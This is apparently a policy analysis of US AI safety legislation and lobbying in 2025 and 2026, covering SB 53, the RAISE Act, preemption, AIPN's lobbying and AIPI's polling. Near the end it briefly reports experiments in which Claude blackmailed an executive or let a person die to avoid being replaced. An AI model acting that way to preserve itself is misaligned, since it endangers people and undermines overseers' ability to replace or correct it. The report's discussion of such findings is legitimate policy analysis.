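SB 53 became law that September. It kept SB 1047's computing threshold, its requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, its whistleblower protections and its proposed public computing cluster. However, its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not create a state board, require a shutdown capability or ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025)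 explains that late amendments also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and protection for contractors who report wrongdoing. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation that caused harm would have been at least $10 million, because every newly trained model the bill covered cost more than $100 million.

This is close to what Anthropic had proposed for SB 1047, down to the 15 days for reporting most incidents. Companies write their own plans, and the state can penalise them for misleading the public or not following the plans. But SB 53 leaves out Anthropic's proposal to tie liability for a catastrophe to the quality of the company's plan, so it is weaker than either side's position in the August 2024 poll. Anthropic supported SB 53. The committee's list of supporters doesn't include AIPI or AIPN, but it does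 include the Center for AI Policy, an unrelated group with a similar name.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes how Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill into line with SB 53. The signed law, which takes effect in January 2027, has no deployment ban and caps fines for repeat violations at $3 million.

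RAISE kept SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue rules, which gives New York a more active regulator than California has. The sponsors' announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), does not mention AIPI or AIPN.

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its transparency rules are almost the same as California's, but it also requires the independent audits that were removed from SB 53. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts that the audits will work well. Companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete by being lenient, and the act gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed standards. No known record shows that AIPI or AIPN campaigned for the New York or Illinois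 law.

### Preemption from 2025 to 2026

The fight over SB 1047 already included the argument that Congress should set the rules. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quotes an August 2024 letter to Wiener that warned of "a patchwork of state laws" and argued that federal policy would encourage innovation and help the United States shape global standards. Wiener replied that he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his bill but expected passing one to be "an uphill fight". In the Colson-Ball poll, 47% of voters wanted California to lead if Congress did nothing, while 34% wanted only the federal government to regulate AI.

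The first major attempt to preempt state AI laws offered no federal rules in exchange. On 22 May 2025, the House narrowly passed its budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on those laws, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt in Congress also failed that year.

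In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that promised draft legislation and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. A leaked draft of the order had named SB 53 as a burdensome law, but the final version did not. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubted that the commission had the power to override state AI laws, so they considered Congress the more likely route to preemption.

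Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In return, it would create federal rules on transparency, incident reports and independent audits. It would also authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI testing office, and make it a regulator. The bill was still a discussion draft in July.

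Bullock argues for a national regime because the federal government has far more expertise than any state and could set minimum standards for safety plans and license the auditors. This is a stronger argument than the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. He notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, can comply with SB 53 by publishing a brief, general plan, whereas federal regulators could insist on a better one. Phillips-Robins and Singer write that the patchwork has been less of a problem than many people feared, because New York copied so much of California's law. Both states can also let companies comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard.

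Even so, Bullock would reject the draft as written because its preemption is too broad. He expects courts to look at what a state law does, not only at how legislators worded it. In a case about federal meat inspection law, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses. By similar reasoning, courts could strike down a child-safety rule for chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. The draft would also stop states from responding to new risks until at least 2029.

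That June, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,007 likely voters about states' powers to regulate AI. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let them act until Congress passes a federal law, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. The other 14% were unsure. Among Republicans, only 20% favoured barring states entirely.

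AIPI called preemption the "weakest-performing proposal" in the survey and noted that 70% wanted states to keep some authority, at least for now. This is strong evidence that voters oppose a moratorium like the one in 2025, but much weaker evidence that they oppose the Great American AI Act, because the largest group wanted states to act only until Congress did. Some of those voters might accept the draft's three-year preemption in exchange for its federal rules, and others might think the rules too weak, but AIPI did not ask about that trade. No known document sets out a formal position on preemption from either AIPI or AIPN.

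## Congress in 2025 and 2026: briefings, lobbying and named bills

The AI Policy Network (AIPN) does much of its work in Congress over private dinners. By mid-2025 it had held more than two dozen events in about a year, about half with members of each party. Each lasted one to three hours. Starr wrote in his appeal that AIPN talked to lawmakers directly about AGI and loss of control, and less about AI's current harms. He thought few other groups combined that frankness with such good access.

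After Beall briefed the House Democratic Caucus on superintelligence, Representative Ted Lieu, the caucus's vice chair, reposted Beall's tweet about the event. The repost was friendly, but it is weak evidence that the briefing changed Lieu's mind, because he had been working on AI proposals since at least 2023.

AIPN also hired people with contacts in both parties. One firm, Skyline Capitol, assigned it Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican who left the House in 2023, and two of his former aides. Another, the Vogel Group, advised on strategy and arranged introductions. AIPN's own reports for 2026 list former aides to Democrats, including Carrie Adams, who worked for Nancy Pelosi and Chuck Schumer, and Ethan Saxon, a former deputy chief of staff to Senator Richard Blumenthal. In spring 2026, AIPN added a second former Republican congressman, Drew Ferguson of Georgia.

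### Mark Beall's testimony

On 25 June 2025, Beall testified for AIPN at a hearing on AI and China held by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists two other witnesses: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank.

Beall argued that the United States was in two races, one against China for commercial and military advantage and the other to superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it. He wanted to stop China from obtaining American chips and models, and to spread American AI at home and abroad, partly through deregulation. He also urged Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI for loss-of-control and weaponisation risks. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he wanted narrow talks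 with China about guardrails for superintelligence, as long as each side could verify what the other was doing.

Beall was more specific when answering members' questions. He called measures like the Chip Security Act "absolutely instrumental" in preventing the diversion of American chips. He recommended the Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese users from getting round export controls by renting restricted chips through cloud services. He wanted Congress to consider when a model becomes too dangerous to publish openly, since Chinese developers can download open models and run them on chips they already have. He described an AI system that could build its own successors as the "very clear red line".

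Representative Darin LaHood asked about the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Beall said that thousands of state bills would slow American companies down, but that polls showed the public wanted federal guardrails. He said Congress would ideally provide both guardrails and preemption. His answer is not a formal AIPN position, but it suggests that AIPN could accept preemption in exchange for federal rules, which the moratorium then before Congress did not include.

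Beall defended early regulation by comparing AI to nuclear power, where he thought a laissez-faire approach had led to an accident and then to excessive regulation. His history is doubtful, since the United States was licensing reactors long before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The political argument is stronger, because a company that fears harsh rules after a disaster has a reason to accept modest ones now.

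### What AIPN spent and which bills it listed

AIPN reported $264,000 of lobbying in its own name through September 2025, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1. Of that, $124,000 was for the third quarter, which leaves $140,000 for the second, when AIPN first registered. Skyline reported $85,000 from AIPN over the same period. Its total for the year was $130,000, according to Congress.wiki, so it received $45,000 in the fourth quarter.

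Legis1 adds AIPN's and Skyline's figures to get $349,000. But organisations that lobby in their own name normally include payments to outside firms in their totals, so this sum may count Skyline's $85,000 twice. Either way, AIPN's total is small compared with the more than $53 million that lobbying firms earned from AI work in the first quarter of 2026, as Oprysko (2026) reported for Bloomberg Law.

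The table shows the main bills and topics in AIPN's first-quarter *Lobbying Report*, from April 2026, and the additions in its second-quarter *Lobbying Report*, from July.

| Area | Listed in April and July | Added in July |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | AI Guardrails Act of 2026 (S. 4113), monitoring of foreign AGI development, Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919) | House and Senate defence authorisation bills |
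| Trade | Chip Security Act, Remote Access Security Act, Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, three bills on export-control enforcement and administration | AI OVERWATCH Act, MATCH Act |
| Science | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), AI Whistleblower Protection Act, TEST AI Act, VET AI Act, GUARDRAILS Act (S. 4216) | AI Incident Reporting Act, CREATE AI Act |
| Budget | Research on AI alignment and control, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing office | Several numbered bills |

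A listing shows that AIPN lobbied on a bill, but not that it supported the bill. Beall's testimony shows that AIPN supported the Chip Security and Remote Access Security Acts. On CAISI, the reports describe the issue as "codifying and funding" the office, which suggests support rather than opposition.

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would direct the National Security Agency to write an "AI security playbook", in the words of a headline in Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. The playbook would cover how to protect advanced AI from theft by foreign adversaries. The bill fits AIPN's stated interest in data-centre security, so AIPN probably supports it.

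The AI Guardrails Act appears to concern limits on the military's use of AI. It is a different bill from the GUARDRAILS Act, which AIPN listed under science. At the hearing, Beall had described a world full of "killer robots" as a dystopian nightmare and called for clear American policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

The VET AI Act would create guidelines for outside audits of AI systems. Legis1 also found antitrust and liability among AIPN's topics in 2025, but neither word appears in the two reports from 2026. Export controls take up much more space in those reports, and they are probably easier to raise with a Republican Congress.

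### The bill closest to licensing

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed AI licensing in 2023, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It would require developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047, to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, they would also have to hand over information that could include source code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves).

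Nobody could sell, release or openly publish a covered system without meeting these requirements. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

The department would offer classified tests to estimate how likely a system was to escape human control, deceive its operators or become a weapon for an adversary. It would then give the developer a report on the risks. The bill requires developers only to take part and provide information, and their systems do not have to pass. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) nevertheless reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met "required safety criteria". On a plain reading of the bill, a company could release a model that had done badly in every test, whereas a licensing law would let the government refuse permission.

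The bill is also vague about when a developer has done enough to count as participating. The department might therefore be able to delay a release by asking for more material, which would give it some of the power of a licensing body without any clear standard for using it.

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing and any need for a new office or agency. The programme would also develop options for managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. Collecting test results before designing a licence is sensible, because regulators would otherwise have to guess which dangers to test for. But Congress would not have to act on the plan, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

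No known document shows AIPN or AIPI endorsing S. 2938, but AIPN very probably supports it. AIPN lobbied on the bill in both quarters in the table, and the bill's programme closely resembles the one Beall had requested three months before the senators introduced it. Both involve classified testing for loss of control and weaponisation, to give Congress better information. The resemblance doesn't show that Beall inspired the bill. Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed testing before deployment in 2023, and Beall did not ask the committee to ban the release of untested models.

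Other groups were more open about their views. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill "a serious attempt" at transparency and accountability. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) described it as an "exciting step" with a few small problems. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day the senators introduced it.

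### Voluntary or required review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI developers to voluntarily submit models for a government review of security risks, according to *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a USA Today report reprinted in the Miami Herald. Eight days later, the AI Policy Institute began its *AI Safety Majority* survey, which also covered state laws. In the survey, voters preferred mandatory to voluntary review of the most capable models by 65% to 22%.

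AIPI surveyed its 1,007 respondents on 10 and 11 June through online panels that people choose to join. It weighted the results by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The reported margin of error is 4.2 points, but it doesn't account for every way people who join survey panels differ from other voters. In its defence, AIPI says YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. The lead is 43 points, so it would remain even if the error were well above 4.2 points.

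Question wording mattered more. Across eight questions on federal oversight, support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. USA Today reported 68% support for a "formal review process", while AIPI's report gives 65% for a question with nearly the same description. The newspaper probably used another AIPI question, which compared AI review to the review of new drugs and got 68%.

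AIPI overstated one result. A chart heading says that every oversight measure AIPI tested had the support of at least 65% of Republicans. That is true of the eight measures in the chart, but elsewhere in the survey only 61% of Republicans preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones.

Voters also preferred mandatory standards, by 66% to 21%, to a ban on more powerful AI that would last until research showed such systems were safe. But when the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. AIPI concluded that people were rejecting an unregulated industry more than asking for prohibition. Its polling on data centres backs this up, as support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included AI guardrails.

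How close does all this come to a licence? The main difference is what happens when the government doesn't like what it finds.

| | Review required? | Could the government block release? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | No | No |
| "Required review" in AIPI's survey | Yes | AIPI's report does not say |
| S. 2938 | Yes | If the developer doesn't take part |
| Licensing law | Yes | Yes |

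The drug comparison comes closest to licensing, because American regulators can refuse to approve a drug. Voters preferred that approach to lighter regulation by 68% to 20%. This result is still weaker evidence of support for licensing than the response to AIPI's 2024 question, which specified that a government board would have to certify each model.

Authorising the federal AI testing office also had broad support, with 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans in favour. Authorisation, which AIPN has also been lobbying on, would give the existing office a firmer legal basis. It would not by itself create a new agency or give the office power over releases, although the Great American AI Act draft would make the office a regulator.

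### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, an idea that Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) attributed to progressives. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026).

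AIPN's July report covers April to June, so it could not have listed the bill. AIPI's survey was also too early to ask voters about it. Given a choice between standards and a ban, voters preferred standards, but 82% also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it, which amounts to a conditional ban. People often find it easier to agree with a statement than to disagree, so the forced choice is probably the better guide to their views.

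Beall's testimony did not go nearly as far as the Sanders-Casar position. He rejected both "techno-optimist" and "doomer" views, and spoke of guardrails for superintelligence rather than prohibition. He testified more than a year before the bill, so AIPN's view may have changed.

### Three bills on chips

AIPI conducted another survey on 18 June 2026, asking 1,023 likely voters about three bills on the export of AI technology. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.9 points.

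| Bill | What AIPI says it would do | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Strengthen Congress's oversight of exports of advanced chips and AI technology to countries of concern | 66% | 13% |
| MATCH Act | Require allies to match American controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China | 63% | 14% |
| Chip Security Act | Require chip exporters to add security checks and report signs of diversion to banned users | 60% | 15% |

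Republicans were the most supportive of all three. The gap was widest on the MATCH Act, which 77% of Republicans supported, compared with 59% of Democrats and 50% of independents. About two-thirds of all voters said keeping powerful AI from adversaries should come first, while 21% chose faster innovation.

Colson said that "voters support smart export controls, regardless of political party", and that they consistently put security ahead of commercial innovation. "Smart" is his own favourable description, so the comment comes close to supporting the bills' general approach, but it doesn't endorse any of the three.

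The poll shows how the two organisations' work fits together. AIPN lobbied on all three bills in the same quarter, and the OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts were new to its list. A congressional office could hear the policy case from AIPN and see AIPI's evidence that voters agreed. That evidence is limited, because few voters are likely to know these bills, and a question about denying chips to "banned countries or users" doesn't test how they would feel about lost sales or a dispute with an ally.

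### AIPI's claim of credit

In its 2026 appeal, the AI Policy Institute wrote that at the start of 2025, hardly anyone in or around Congress was talking about superintelligence, AGI or the risk of losing control of AI. It said more than 30 members had since publicly discussed these subjects without dismissing them, and claimed "substantial credit for a sizable portion of this shift". It called Beall's testimony a turning point.

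The hearing supports the claim that interest was growing. AIPI quotes the AI newsletter Transformer, which said lawmakers had shown a level of awareness "unthinkable just months ago". In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Beall for telling members plainly that AI might make people unemployable. He also quoted Peter Wildeford, who adopted Beall's phrase about humanity racing against time. Wildeford later became AIPI's head of policy, so his praise is weaker independent evidence of AIPI's influence.

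The transcript contains some direct evidence that Beall influenced members of Congress. Representative Jill Tokuda told him that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is among the largest existential threats. She then asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. Representative Nathaniel Moran agreed with Beall's red line about AI that builds its successors.

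But several members had arrived with these concerns. Before any witness spoke, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AGI. He also said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Moran brought up AI conducting its own research before Beall mentioned it at the hearing. AIPN could have briefed either man beforehand, but it has not published a list of its dinner guests.

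Anthropic's influence was at least as visible that day. Krishnamoorthi and Representative Neal Dunn both asked about its experiments, in which Claude had blackmailed an executive or let a person die to avoid being replaced. Krishnamoorthi also mentioned an earlier meeting with Clark. These findings would have worried some members even without AIPN.

Other groups were making the same case. ControlAI, which wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 and helped constituents send over 195,000 messages. The Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026) filed its own lobbying report that January. ControlAI's count includes staff, while AIPI's covers only members who spoke publicly, so the two aren't directly comparable. The groups probably reached some of the same offices.

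In its appeal, AIPI doesn't name the 30 members or say which of them it or AIPN had met. A fair test would compare what members said before and after a briefing with what similar members said without one. Without that information, it is unclear how many of the 30 would have spoken up anyway, but it is reasonable to credit Beall with helping to put superintelligence on the record at one important hearing, and AIPN with holding many private conversations about it.
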